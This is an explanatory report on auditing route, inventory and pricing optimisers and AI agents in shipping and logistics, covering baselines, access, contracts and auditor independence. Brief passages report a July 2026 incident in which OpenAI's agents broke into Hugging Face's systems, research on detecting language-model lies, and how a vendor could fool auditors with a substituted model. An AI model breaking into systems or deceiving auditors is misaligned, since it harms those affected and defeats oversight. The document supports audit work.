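# Auditing Opaque Optimisers in Commodity Trade and Logistics

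## What these systems decide and what their operators cannot see

An optimiser is software that chooses routes, prices, orders or schedules to improve a stated score. Commodity traders, shipping companies, retailers and ports use optimisers to decide which ship carries a cargo, how fast it sails, how much stock a warehouse orders and what a customer pays for freight. Companies have used mathematical programs for part of this work for decades, and have more recently added neural networks that learn an ordering or routing rule from past data, and AI agents, which use a language model to read messages, operate other software and act on what they find.

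The operator is the institution that delegates decisions to the optimiser and answers for the results. Many operators buy the optimiser from another firm, the vendor, or pay that firm to run it. An operator sees the optimiser's plans and, later, the bills. Often it cannot see why the software produced one plan rather than another, and it may have no good way to tell whether its old method would have done as well. An audit tries to answer these questions using evidence the operator can obtain.

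### One cargo, from forecast to execution

An invented grain exporter hires ships for 240 voyages a year. When its own staff planned the voyages, each cost $900,000 on average, or $216 million a year in total. A vendor's optimiser now plans them. Real operators can be much larger. Greiner, a senior director at Cargill Ocean Transportation, the shipping arm of the agricultural trader Cargill, writes in *Navigating to net zero* that it has about 650 chartered vessels and makes more than 4,500 voyages a year.

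Suppose an optimiser must plan the shipment of 60,000 tonnes of maize from Santos in Brazil to Alexandria in Egypt. It starts from forecasts of the price of fuel over the next month, the weather on the route, the queue of ships outside Alexandria and the daily hire of a suitable vessel. Its objective is the quantity it has to raise or lower, including the weight given to each part. Here it has to lower the total cost of hire, fuel and port fees, plus $20,000 for every day of expected delay. Its constraints are the limits that a plan must meet. The ship must have room for the whole cargo, its hull must not lie too deep for the harbour, and the maize must arrive before the last date in the sales contract.

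The search compares plans that meet those limits. Suppose two remain, and the optimiser adds a weight of $20,000 to a plan's cost for each expected day of delay. A slow passage costs $880,000 and has an expected delay of one day, so it scores $900,000. A faster passage costs $905,000 and has no expected delay, so it scores $905,000. The optimiser picks the slow passage because its score is lower. If the weight were above $25,000, it would pick the faster one. An operator that does not know the weight cannot tell whether a ship was late because of bad luck, a faulty forecast or a delay the software was set to accept.

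Objectives in commercial use contain similar exchange rates. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes ordering software trained at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba on two measures: the share of days on which a product runs out, and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse. In one set of tests, lowering the first by one percentage point counted about as much as lowering the second by two days.

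Once a decision is made, somebody has to hire the ship, book the berth and send speed orders to the captain. Staff who do this by hand have a chance to notice a bad plan, but software is now taking over some of the work. ZeroNorth (2026), a maritime technology company, launched an agent called Propel in August that draws up a voyage plan, sends it to the captain, revises it based on the captain's reply and keeps the operator "in the loop". ZeroNorth says that when the weather worsens, the agent immediately replans and leaves the choice to the operator's staff. Cargill is one of three customers with early access. All of this is the vendor's own description, and the usefulness of the staff's review will depend on how much time and information they have when the choice reaches them.

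### Three kinds of optimiser

A mathematical solver works on a model that people have written out as formulas. In the usual arrangement, called "predict, then optimise", one program forecasts demand or prices, and the solver takes the forecast as given and computes the best plan. An auditor with access can read the objective, its weights, every constraint and the forecast for the day in question. Many solvers also report a lower bound, a proven limit below which the cost of a permitted plan cannot fall. But the auditor cannot tell from any of this whether the model matches the trade. If nobody wrote down that Alexandria works more slowly during a holiday, the solver will plan as though the port were working at its normal speed.

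A learned policy is a rule that a neural network has acquired from data. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, a paper by researchers at Amazon, write such a policy as

a_t = π_θ(z_t)

where z_t is the situation at time t (past demand, costs, stock in hand), a_t is the action, such as the number of units to buy, and θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training replays past demand, works out what the policy's orders would have cost, and shifts θ a little in the direction that lowers the cost, many times over. The method optimises the order directly, so a separate forecast may never appear, and neither does a list of rejected plans. The auditor can read what went in, what came out and which objective the developers used in training. The weights are also there to read, for anyone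 with access, but they do not state a reason.

(The weights inside a network and the weights in an objective are different things. An operator may set the latter in an afternoon. Nobody sets the former by hand.)

The third kind, the AI agent, takes its instructions in ordinary language. Told to find a cheap and reliable berth in Alexandria, it may query a port's booking system, write to a terminal, read the reply and confirm a slot. An auditor can read its instructions, its messages and its calls to other programs, which makes an agent look more open than a neural network that outputs order quantities, but these records only partly explain its choices. "Cheap and reliable" doesn't specify how much extra to pay to avoid a delay, so the auditor has to infer the trade-off the agent applied from the choices it made. If the agent explains a choice in writing, the same language model generates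 the explanation, which may not match what produced the choice.

Products combine these parts. The invented exporter's vendor uses a learned forecast of port queues, a solver that chooses the ship and speed, and an agent that writes to ships' masters and terminals. Late ships could be caused by any of them, so an auditor who receives a complaint has to establish early which part makes which decision.

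### How much companies already delegate

Xie and colleagues, some of whom work for Alibaba's Taobao & Tmall Group, report that since October 2025 a single learned policy has managed replenishment for all the products that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its retail platform. The policy covers more than 100,000 products, about 20 main warehouses and over a million product-warehouse pairs. They estimate that stock sits in the warehouses for a day or two less than under the earlier methods.

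Claims about other companies need more care. The law firm Foley & Lardner states in an article on Mondaq that Walmart uses AI agents to replenish stock and reroute shipments autonomously, and that agents at Flexport, an American freight forwarder, run about 40% of its forwarding operations. Walmart's own pages support the rerouting. In July, Walmart (2025) described a system in Mexico that detects surplus stock and automatically sends it to stores that need it, and claimed that this had saved more than $55 million. However, the tools it listed as "agentic" on the same page answer questions from staff. In December, Walmart (2025) described specialised agents that continuously make small decisions about routes, drivers and timing for home deliveries.

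It is less clear how far Walmart has automated replenishment. A Walmart executive told Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, that forecasting tools can adjust replenishment schedules and that the company's systems correct problems without constant manual intervention. Walmart also lists "deciding where inventory lives" as part of its agents' work. Neither statement establishes that an agent places purchase orders without human approval.

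The gap is wider for Flexport. *AI agents that automate customs, cut costs, and remove friction* describes an agent that looks for unused container space and presents its recommendations "for approval and execution", which suggests a person still signs off. The page does not give the 40% figure, so for now the law firm is the only source for it.

C.H. Robinson, which S&P Global (2025) calls the largest freight broker in the United States, publishes more numbers than most. C.H. Robinson (2026) reports hundreds of connected agents in its operations and automated appointments at 42,000 locations. It also reports that truckloads whose orders and appointments went through AI had 7% better on-time pickups on average. This is a correlation from the company's own analysis. If the agents handled the simpler shipments, those would probably have been picked up on time more often anyway.

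### Four sources of opacity

Operators tend to call all of this software a black box. The phrase covers at least four different obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Vendor secrecy is the most familiar reason operators cannot see how a system makes decisions. The vendor knows the objective, the weights on its parts and the record of past decisions, but keeps them secret to protect its business. Even published accounts have gaps for this reason. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they left out many details of the Alibaba system because of corporate confidentiality. Operators can remedy this through the contract, and they have the most bargaining power before they sign it. Foley & Lardner advise manufacturers to require accessible decision logs, the vendor's cooperation with audits and the means to override the software. They also warn that standard contracts cap the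 vendor's liability at the fees paid, often no more than a year's subscription.

Even when nothing is secret, there can be too many decisions for a person to read. If the policy reviewed each of Alibaba's million product-warehouse pairs once a week, it would make more than 50 million decisions a year. A person who spent one minute on each would need over 400 working years to read them. The invented exporter has only 240 voyages a year, but if the optimiser revises every plan four times a day over a 25-day passage, it makes 24,000 revisions a year. Contract clauses cannot reduce these numbers, but statistical methods can help: automatic checks on every decision, a random sample for close reading, and experiments that compare total results with and without the optimiser.

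Learned weights would remain obscure if the vendor handed over every file and the optimiser made one decision a month. The networks at Alibaba have up to billions of parameters. The remedy is to test behaviour and, where the operator has a say in the design, to demand a form of output that people can check. Xie and colleagues did the latter with an old idea from inventory theory, the base stock, which is a target for the total stock in hand and on its way. Their network sets the target, and simple arithmetic does the rest:

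order = max(target − stock, 0)

With a target of 500 units and 420 in hand or in transit, the system orders 80. A buyer can judge whether a target of 500 is absurd. The team says it used this structure mainly to speed up training and improve results, and notes that a network could in principle learn to undo it, because the target may depend on current stock. The structure therefore makes a decision easier to question but doesn't guarantee that the rule behind it is simple.

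An auditor can test a policy's behaviour without access to its weights. Theory predicts, for example, that a sensible policy buys less when more stock is already in hand or on order. Maggiar and colleagues looked for such patterns in the policies they had trained and found many of them. An auditor can do something similar by giving a policy the same situation repeatedly and changing only the stock level. Each retraining produces new weights that need a new test, and Alibaba aims to retrain its policy about every six weeks.

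The last obstacle arises when agents act through other firms' systems. According to Logistics Update Africa's *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays*, pricing a shipment from Shanghai means choosing between two ports and accounting for 43 terminals that charge different fees. One of the company's agents checks the terminals' websites every day and monitors incoming emails for changes. If a customer disputes a quote three months later, after a terminal's web page has changed, the agent's code may be open and its instructions clear, but the terminal has no obligation to help the auditor find out what the page said.

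*When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* (Roy and Das, 2026) proposes a market in which a buyer's agent asks every carrier's agent for an offer and books the best combination. Roy and Das write for IBM Consulting, which hopes to build the connections, but they accept that the market would need verified identities for agents, honest rankings and a record of the evidence behind each decision. An operator can take equivalent measures today by saving a copy of whatever its agent reads and sends, limiting what the agent may commit it to, and agreeing with its main terminals and carriers that they will keep matching records.

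### Is the gain real, and is the operator still in control?

At the end of the first year, the invented exporter's vendor reports a saving of 12%. Measured against the old bill of $216 million, that would be $25.92 million, or $108,000 a voyage. The exporter's board wants an auditor to determine whether the saving is real and whether the exporter can still control the system.

The 12% saving may be partly due to cheap fuel, a quiet year in the ports or costs that have moved to another department, and the auditor can investigate each of these with records and experiments. Even if the whole saving is genuine, it measures only how the optimiser performed on average, in that year's conditions, on the objective it had. Control concerns what the exporter could do if the conditions or its own wishes changed. An operator has lost control when it cannot say what the system is optimising for, change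 the system's decisions, or run the operation without it, and this can happen while costs are falling.

Foley & Lardner warn manufacturers that an agent tasked with freeing up working capital could cut safety stock, the reserve against surprises, on the basis of outdated supplier data. The accounts would show a saving, and an accurate measurement would confirm it, until demand arrived and the production line stopped.

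The same change can both save money and reduce the operator's control. Part of the invented exporter's verified 12% saving might be the salaries of planners it no longer employs. If a buyer's government then asked for grain within two weeks at almost any price, somebody would have to raise the $20,000 weight on delay that same day. If only the vendor can change that number, and nobody at the exporter has planned a voyage by hand since the previous spring, the exporter would have to wait for the vendor.

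## Stating the claimed gain and securing access to test it

The hypothetical exporter's vendor reports that shipping has become "12% more efficient". That phrase could describe several results, some worth millions of dollars less than others. Before testing anything, the auditor should get the vendor and the exporter to agree in writing on one claim that evidence could disprove. The auditor then needs enough access and independence to look for that evidence.

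### Turning 12% into a claim that can fail

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew on 74 earlier studies and a survey of 128 practitioners to list what an audit should cover when it tests an AI system's robustness, its ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions change. They write that before anyone can judge the evidence for a claim, the claim must name the system, the behaviour, the passing result and the conditions. A claim about savings needs the same details, and a few more because costs can move between accounts.

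It is unclear even which quantity the vendor's phrase refers to. If "efficiency" means voyages per dollar, a 12% rise cuts the cost of a voyage by 1 − 1/1.12, or 10.7%. On the invented exporter's old bill of $216 million, that saves about $2.8 million a year less than a 12% cost cut would.

A saving can be much larger per voyage than per tonne. A ship that carries 60,000 tonnes for $900,000 costs $15 a tonne. If the optimiser cuts the cost of the voyage by 12%, to $792,000, but loads only 54,000 tonnes, the cost per tonne is $14.67. The saving per tonne is then only 2.2%, and the exporter needs more voyages to move the same harvest.

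The vendor may also have counted only the voyages on which the exporter's staff accepted the optimiser's plan. If the software saved 12% on 200 voyages and nothing on the other 40, the saving over the whole year was 10%. The claim should therefore cover every voyage over at least a full year, to include both the harvest and the quiet months.

Lastly, the claim has to include what was held constant. Lloyd's List reports on a study of bulk carriers owned and operated by the Japanese trading company Marubeni. NAPA, a Finnish maritime software company, recalculated all their voyages in 2021 and found that they could have used up to 7.3% less fuel with the same departure and arrival times, so none of the saving can come from arriving later. The claim is also clear about the quantity, period and voyages. However, 7.3% is a maximum rather than an average, and it comes from a simulation, so it is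 an estimate of what was possible and not a measured saving.

If the invented exporter's auditor finds that average loads did not change, cost per voyage is a fair unit, and the vendor and the exporter could agree on this wording: "In its first twelve months, across all 240 voyages, the optimiser cut the average cost of a voyage by at least 12% compared with what the exporter's own planners would have achieved with the same cargoes, delivery dates and safety rules. Costs include demurrage (the charge for holding a ship longer than agreed), the financing of stock and the vendor's fee."

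### The exporter's ledger

The vendor's figure covers hire, fuel and port fees, which together fell by $108,000 a voyage. The auditor looks for other costs in the accounts of the invented exporter's port, finance and purchasing departments, and compares them with the saving.

| Item | Change per voyage | Change per year (240 voyages) |
|---|---|---|
| Hire, fuel and port fees | −$108,000 | −$25.92 million |
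| Demurrage | +$25,000 | +$6.00 million |
| Financing of stock | +$14,000 | +$3.36 million |
| Vendor's fee | +$18,000 | +$4.32 million |
| Net change | −$51,000 | −$12.24 million |

The net gain is $51,000 a voyage, or 5.7% of the old cost of $900,000. The claim of 12% has failed, although the optimiser may still be worth having. (For now the ledger takes $900,000 as the right estimate of what a voyage would have cost without the optimiser. That figure needs its own test.)

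The auditor should roughly check that each line is plausible. If a cargo of maize is worth $12 million and the exporter borrows at 6% a year, it pays about $2,000 in interest for each day it owns the cargo. An extra $14,000 therefore means that it owned each cargo for about a week longer, perhaps because ships sailed more slowly and the grain waited in Santos beforehand. If the shipping records don't show the extra week, the auditor should ask where the $14,000 came from. The auditor must also avoid counting a cost twice. If the hire already includes the days a ship spent waiting, the demurrage line should include only charges on top of the hire.

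The ledger can also reveal a badly chosen objective. Suppose the extra demurrage came from one added day of delay per voyage. That day cost the exporter $27,000 including interest, but the optimiser's objective priced it at $20,000. At $27,000, the optimiser would have picked the faster passage to Alexandria, which cost $25,000 more than the slow one. The fault is in the weight the objective gives to delay, which the exporter can correct.

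### Where else the costs may have gone

Some costs never reach the operator's accounts. The net gain has to include them too, so the auditor should check the usual places:

- Suppliers may store grain for longer while they wait for a cheaper ship. Their storage bills show the cost now, and their prices may show it next season.
- Crews may get less rest if the optimiser shortens port stays or keeps changing their orders. The auditor can compare the ships' records of working hours before and after.
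- Customers may hold more stock because arrivals have become less predictable. The spread of arrival times matters here as well as the average.
- Maintenance may slip if the optimiser keeps a ship in service past the date for cleaning its hull. This year's hire falls, and next year's fuel bill rises.
- Safety stock may shrink, as in the earlier case of the stopped production line.
- Later periods may carry the cost of a discount that the optimiser obtained by committing the exporter to a carrier for three years.

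Foley & Lardner's article on Mondaq gives further hypothetical cases. In one, an agent mistakes delayed data for a late shipment and pays for air freight, but the original shipment arrives on time. In another, an agent sends temperature-sensitive goods around a bottleneck, and the heat on the new route spoils them. A report on routing costs could easily omit both losses, because a company may record the cost of urgent freight under the factory that needed the parts and the cost of damaged goods under insurance.

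It helps to keep two totals, one for the operator and one for everyone affected. If a supplier accepts $10,000 less for the same work, the exporter gains $10,000 and the supplier loses it. A private exporter may be content with that, but it doesn't help a public port authority that wants to cut the cost of trade.

### What each level of access can answer

The ledger needs invoices and little else. Other questions need a closer look at the optimiser.

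| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Results only (plans, invoices, arrival times) | What did voyages cost, and how often were they late? | Why did the optimiser prefer one plan to another? |
| Ability to submit test cases | Does the plan change sensibly when fuel prices, port queues or the weight on delay change? | Does the version under test also plan the real voyages? |
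| Logs | What did the optimiser know when it made a past decision, and which part of the product made it? | How would it act in conditions it has not met? |
| Code and weights | Which objective and constraints did the developers write down, and does any rule favour a particular port or carrier? | What do missing settings and outside services contribute? |

Black-box access lets an auditor query a system and see only its answers, while white-box access exposes its inner workings. Researchers disagree about what grey-box access, which lies between the two, includes. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having the logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions without the model's weights, which is the typical position of a company that deploys another firm's model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*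 (2026), it means a partial view of the model's internals. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) uses the term for tests that draw on knowledge of the client's organisation and users, even if the model stays closed. A vendor that promises "grey-box access" could mean any of these, so a contract should list the specific files and functions the auditor will be able to use.

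The access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors. For each of three audit tasks, they varied the network's access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries it had, and the network's own size.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. With reasonably large auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing more of the model's internals generally reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, probably because a gap between average outputs is already visible in the outputs. The invented exporter's claimed 12% saving is also a gap between two averages, the average cost of a voyage with and without the optimiser. None of the three tasks involved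 logistics, but by analogy an auditor testing that saving should press for complete invoices before asking for the model's weights.

In the second task, the auditing network had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the network scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the detection score by 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layers raised it by about 0.11 more.

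A dishonest vendor could try the same trick by answering the auditor's test cases with a better version of the optimiser than the one that plans real voyages. Because a voyage plan contains more information than a yes or no, an auditor could catch a clumsy substitution by checking the plan against the cargo, dates and harbour depth in the test, but a plan from a carefully tuned copy would pass those checks. The auditor would need to confirm that the tested version matches the live one, for example by having the vendor rerun past voyages from the logged inputs and comparing the new plans with those the exporter received.

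The third task was to detect lies by four language models, and more transcripts could partly make up for a lack of access to the models' internals. A network trained on 3,000 transcripts with no access to the internals scored 0.90 on average, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored 0.92. Further layers added 0.01 or less each. An auditor who cannot get access to the internals can therefore negotiate for more transcripts instead. But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training, where even the best-equipped averaged 0.67, down from 0.99, so an operator should be wary of any tool that claims to certify an AI agent's explanations as honest.

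Access to code can also leave gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) studied the code that the social network X has published for choosing which posts users see. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the components that produced it. The release has about 615,000 lines, but they found 13 dead ends where working code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The release also contained old code that the system no longer uses. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

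The invented exporter's auditor could have the same problem. The vendor's code might show that the optimiser multiplies days of delay by a weight, while the $20,000 is stored in a separate settings file. By working backwards from one finished voyage plan, the auditor would discover that the file is missing and could then request it.

Vendors have reasonable grounds for protecting trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes two arrangements that can help. A clean room is an isolated environment where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of leaks. A clean team consists of staff who may see the information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. An auditor who also advises rival shipping companies would probably need both.

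Auditors who have access to the software still need to talk to the people who use it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a developer's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. In shipping, those users include the captain who received four different speed orders in a day.

### Who pays the auditor and who picks the sample

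The vendor's incentives affect the evidence before the audit begins. Suppose the invented exporter pays the vendor one-sixth of the reported saving, which is $18,000 on a saving of $108,000 a voyage. If the contract first subtracted the extra demurrage and financing, the saving would be $69,000 and the fee $11,500. The vendor would lose $6,500 a voyage, or $1.56 million a year, so it has a strong reason to keep those two costs out of the calculation.

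The fee may also distort the optimiser's settings. If a change in the settings cuts fuel costs by $6,000 and adds $6,000 of demurrage, the vendor earns another $1,000 and the exporter is $1,000 worse off. A share of the savings can still be a sensible way to pay, since a vendor that saves nothing earns nothing. But the share should be based on the net gain, and somebody with no stake in the fee should calculate it.

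The vendor therefore can't pay the auditor. The manager who bought the software for the exporter may also want it to succeed, so the auditor should report to the exporter's board, which should agree to a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings.

The auditor should also pick the sample. If the vendor offers 20 voyages for close inspection, it can choose 20 that went well. A random draw from all 240 voyages prevents this if the list is complete, which the auditor can check against the exporter's own payments for ship hire.

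A recent investigation of OpenAI shows how tightly an audited company can restrict outside investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Researchers can do honest work under such terms, but their findings can cover only what they are allowed to examine.

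California has now written some rules on auditor independence into law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered AI auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. The auditor also may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A stricter earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

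The state has until January 2029 to open the register, and a private check of shipping costs may well fall outside the law. An operator can still put the stricter 12-month rule in its own contract. It can also borrow from a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under that proposal, evaluators of advanced AI models would have to protect confidential details but would otherwise be largely free to publish their concerns.

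### What the Routescanner assessment examined

One of the few published audits of logistics optimisers examined Routescanner, a service that finds and compares container routes. The Port of Rotterdam Authority set it up in 2017, so other ports had reason to wonder whether it would favour routes through Rotterdam.

The suspicion has a precedent. In the 1980s American Airlines offered its booking system to other airlines. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an audit found that the system put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that American had built the system to give its flights this preference.

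Software Improvement Group (2025), a software assessment firm, examined Routescanner's source code and underlying data for any hidden preference for particular ports or carriers. It also reviewed how the system is built, documented and maintained, and ran experiments across different ports, carriers and routes. It concluded that Routescanner chooses routes only by its stated goals of time, reliability and emissions.

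Combining code review with experiments is better than using either alone, because code review may miss a preference that the data create, and an experiment may reveal a preference without showing its cause. But the account is the assessor's own, on a page that also promotes its services, and it omits the number of test routes, the error rate and the threshold for calling a result neutral. The firm designed the experiments with Routescanner and doesn't say who paid for the assessment.

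The assessment examined favouritism but did not measure savings, and a neutral route finder can still recommend poor routes. A route finder can also favour a port even if its goals name none. For instance, if large ports publish more complete timetables, a search for reliable connections may pick them more often. It is unclear from the published account whether the experiments covered this.

The evidence has also aged. The assessment dates from 2023, and in May 2026 the Port of Rotterdam Authority (2026) announced that it was transferring Routescanner to Royal Dirkzwager, a maritime data company that plans to develop it further. The transfer weakens the original worry about Rotterdam's ownership, but the new owner has its own commercial interests and the software will change. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that changes in the data, the model or the conditions of use can make earlier results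 less representative. A customer relying on the finding today should ask which version the assessors tested.

### Rights to obtain before deployment

Some evidence is impossible to create afterwards. If the invented exporter never kept any voyages away from the optimiser in its first year, no later agreement can supply them. The contract should therefore grant these rights before the software plans its first voyage:

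- Data ownership. The exporter owns its voyage records, the data it supplies, every plan it receives and the decision logs. It may give them to an auditor and keep them after the contract ends.
- Holdouts. The exporter may keep a randomly chosen share of voyages away from the optimiser for comparison. A holdout of 10% means 24 voyages a year, which would cost this vendor $432,000 in fees, so the parties should settle in advance whether the exporter compensates it.
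- Test queries. The auditor may submit an agreed number of invented voyages through the same channel as real ones, without marking them as tests. The exporter must then control the step that hires ships, or a test could charter a real vessel.
- Notice of model changes. The vendor announces each change in advance, puts a version number on every plan and keeps the old version running until an experiment has finished.
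- Exit. The vendor hands over the data, the objective with its weights, and the constraints in a form that another supplier can use, and it keeps the service running during the move.

Notice should cover more than new versions of the main model. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* lists configuration changes, new information sources and changed operating rules among the things that can alter the behaviour of a system based on a language model. The vendor may not control all of these, since if its agent runs on another company's language model, that company can change the agent's behaviour without touching the vendor's code. Practitioners in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues raised a similar concern, and the researchers added a requirement on external components to their list. The exporter should ask the vendor to name the outside models and data services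 it uses and to pass on any notice of changes to them.

The contract should also limit what the optimiser may do alone. Foley & Lardner's Mondaq article recommends requiring a person to decide when spending, quantities or route changes exceed set thresholds. It also says the contract should settle who bears the loss if the override is unavailable. The invented exporter might let the optimiser change a ship's speed freely but require approval for any plan that adds more than $50,000 to a voyage or moves a delivery date. The exporter should also set a monthly limit, because small decisions can add up to a large commitment.

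## Comparing with what would have happened without the optimiser

The invented exporter and its vendor have agreed to compare the optimiser's 240 voyages with what the exporter's own planners would have achieved. The baseline is the estimate of that second result, and the saving depends on it:

saving = (baseline cost − actual cost) / baseline cost

The exporter can add up the actual cost from invoices. It has no invoices for the baseline, because each cargo made only one voyage and the optimiser planned it. Sofar Ocean, which sells voyage planning software, accepts in *How Wayfinder measures voyage optimization gains* (March 2026) that the voyage a ship would have made without its advice can be modelled but not observed.

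When savings are small, a small error in the baseline can greatly distort the reported saving. Suppose a voyage cost $950,000 against a baseline of $1 million, a saving of 5%. If the voyage would really have cost $970,000 without the optimiser, the true saving was 2.1%, so an error of about 3% in the baseline more than doubled the reported saving.

### Rebuilding a voyage that nobody sailed

Syroco, another vendor, has published the steps it follows to build a baseline for fuel. They are typical of the industry:

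1. Build a model of the ship that predicts its fuel use at a given speed in given wind, waves and currents. Vendors call this a digital twin.
2. Obtain a record of the weather. After the voyage, Syroco uses a hindcast, which is a reconstruction of past conditions from observations.
3. Choose a reference route and speed. Syroco takes the passage plan that the ship's master drew up before departure, and assumes a constant speed that reaches port at the desired time.
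4. Run the model along the reference route and along the route the ship really took. The difference in fuel is the saving.
5. Compare the model's figure for the real route with the fuel the ship measured.

Syroco's *How we cut a ship's fuel by 12.4%* (2026) applies the method to a container ship's voyage of about 12 days from Guadeloupe to mainland France. The model estimated that the planned voyage would have used 133.2 tonnes of fuel and the actual one 116.8 tonnes. The two routes were equally long, and Syroco attributes the saving to gentler wind (about 6.8 percentage points), calmer seas (5.0) and better currents (0.6). It calls the result "an estimate, not a meter reading".

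The model can be wrong for many reasons, including hull fouling, the condition of the engine and propeller, fuel quality and errors in the weather data (Mahmoodi et al., 2026). Running both voyages through the same model removes some of these errors. If the model overstates all fuel use by 5%, both figures are 5% too high and the percentage saving doesn't change. But if the vendor compares a modelled baseline with measured fuel use, the 5% overstatement counts as a saving.

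Errors that depend on the weather don't cancel either. The reference route usually meets the rougher seas, so a model that exaggerates the effect of waves will exaggerate the saving. Comparing the model with measured fuel use only partly guards against this, because those measurements cover only the calmer route the ship took. An auditor should also test the model on rough voyages from before the ship used the optimiser.

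### How a baseline speed produced most of a 28% saving

Ships often hurry to a port and then wait outside it for a berth. The Blue Visby system tries to end this by giving each ship a better arrival time, so that it can slow down. According to CBH Group's *CBH welcomes promising shipping emissions reduction results following maiden Blue Visby trial* (2024), the system calculates this time using the weather, the ship's performance and congestion at the destination. CBH, an Australian grain exporter, chartered the two ships in the first trial and belongs to the consortium that developed the system.

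The ships sailed empty to CBH's terminal at Kwinana in March and April 2024. Maritime Professional's *Blue Visby Trial Demonstrates Significant CO2 Emissions Savings* (2024) reported that one of them, the Gerdt Oldendorff, emitted 28.2% less carbon dioxide than it would have at its service speed of 14 knots. But its intended speed for the voyage was 12 knots, and the saving compared with that speed was 7.9%.

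The two percentages are enough to work out how much of the larger one comes from the choice of speed. Set the emissions of the 14-knot voyage at 100:

actual voyage = 100 − 28.2 = 71.8

12-knot voyage = 71.8 / (1 − 0.079) = 78.0

Going from 14 knots to 12 accounts for 22.0 of the 28.2 points, and the ship had planned to do that anyway. The remaining 6.2 points are the difference between the intended voyage and the actual one. (They equal 7.9% of the smaller 12-knot figure.)

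The 14-knot baseline would be right for a ship that was going to sail at 14 knots anyway, such as Maritime Professional's example of a ship that has to speed up to arrive within its charter dates. For this voyage, the intended speed is the better guide to what would have happened, so an auditor should report 7.9%.

The other ship, the Begonia, saved 12.9% compared with sailing at 14 knots. The published average for the two ships is 17.3%, but the simple average of 28.2% and 12.9% is 20.6%, so the consortium must have given the Begonia more weight, presumably because it burned more fuel. Maritime Professional doesn't report the Begonia's saving against its intended speed.

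The participants tested several other benchmarks, based on engine revolutions, contract dates and assumptions about "business as usual". They also had to choose between contract rates and market rates to value the fuel saved and the longer passage. They settled the benchmark by commercial agreement because they needed a figure for the financial benefit, which the system shares among the parties. The agreement is a reasonable way to split money, but it isn't evidence of how the ship would have sailed. An operator that has agreed on a benchmark for the vendor's fee should ask its auditor for a separate estimate.

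News reports can easily omit the qualification. When CBH became the system's first customer, World Grain's *CBH joins emissions reduction platform* reported that the trial had cut carbon emissions by 28%. PortNews' *The second series of prototype trials of the Blue Visby Solution* (2024) gave the range as about 8–28%, which at least gives readers reason to ask what explains the difference.

### Baselines that are too easy to beat

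A baseline is weak if it describes a worse voyage than the crew would have made on its own. A weak baseline makes the optimiser look better than it is, and the error can be large even when every voyage arrives on time.

Kisialiou and Halvorsen-Weare (2026), in *How much can energy-efficient voyage planning save?*, measured its size on one route. They work at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and used its own routing software to simulate 48 weekly crossings from New Orleans to Rotterdam between October 2023 and August 2024. The ship, its load and its 18-day passage stayed the same. For each departure they computed three voyages:

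- Voyage A took the shortest path at constant speed.
- Voyage B took the same path, but the software could vary the speed.
- Voyage C let the software choose both the path and the speed.

Voyage C used 14.22% less energy than A on average, but only 6.96% less than B. An operator whose crews already adjust their speed well could therefore expect about half the 14.22% saving from software that also picks the route.

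Syroco assumes a constant speed in its reference voyage and describes this assumption as conservative. If SINTEF's result holds on other routes, the assumption may instead overstate the saving from the software, since a crew that adjusts its speed to the weather would have achieved part of that saving without it.

The gain from C over B also varied widely by season, which the averages don't show. It was 2–5% in summer and 10–20% in several autumn and winter weeks, with peaks of about 22% and 24% in spring. A vendor that runs a three-month trial in winter could truthfully report a saving several times larger than a summer trial would find, which is another reason for the invented exporter to insist on a full year.

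Precioso, Suárez and colleagues (2026), in *BERS*, used a still more favourable comparison. They simulated an 88-metre cargo ship, with and without rigid sails, departing on each day of 2024 on Atlantic and Pacific crossings. The routes their method chose used 23–59% less energy on average than the great circle, the shortest path over the Earth's surface. Yet they cite an International Maritime Organization estimate that weather routing usually saves 0–5%.

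They point out that the low estimate mainly concerns conventional ships, and that routing can save more when a ship has sails. But sails can't explain the whole difference, because the method still saved 34% in the Atlantic and 23% in the Pacific without them. Part of the rest may come from the ship, which is small and travelled at only about 8 knots, and part from the baseline. On 6 December, the great circle in the Pacific led through waves above the study's 7-metre limit for 78 hours, and a real captain would have gone around them.

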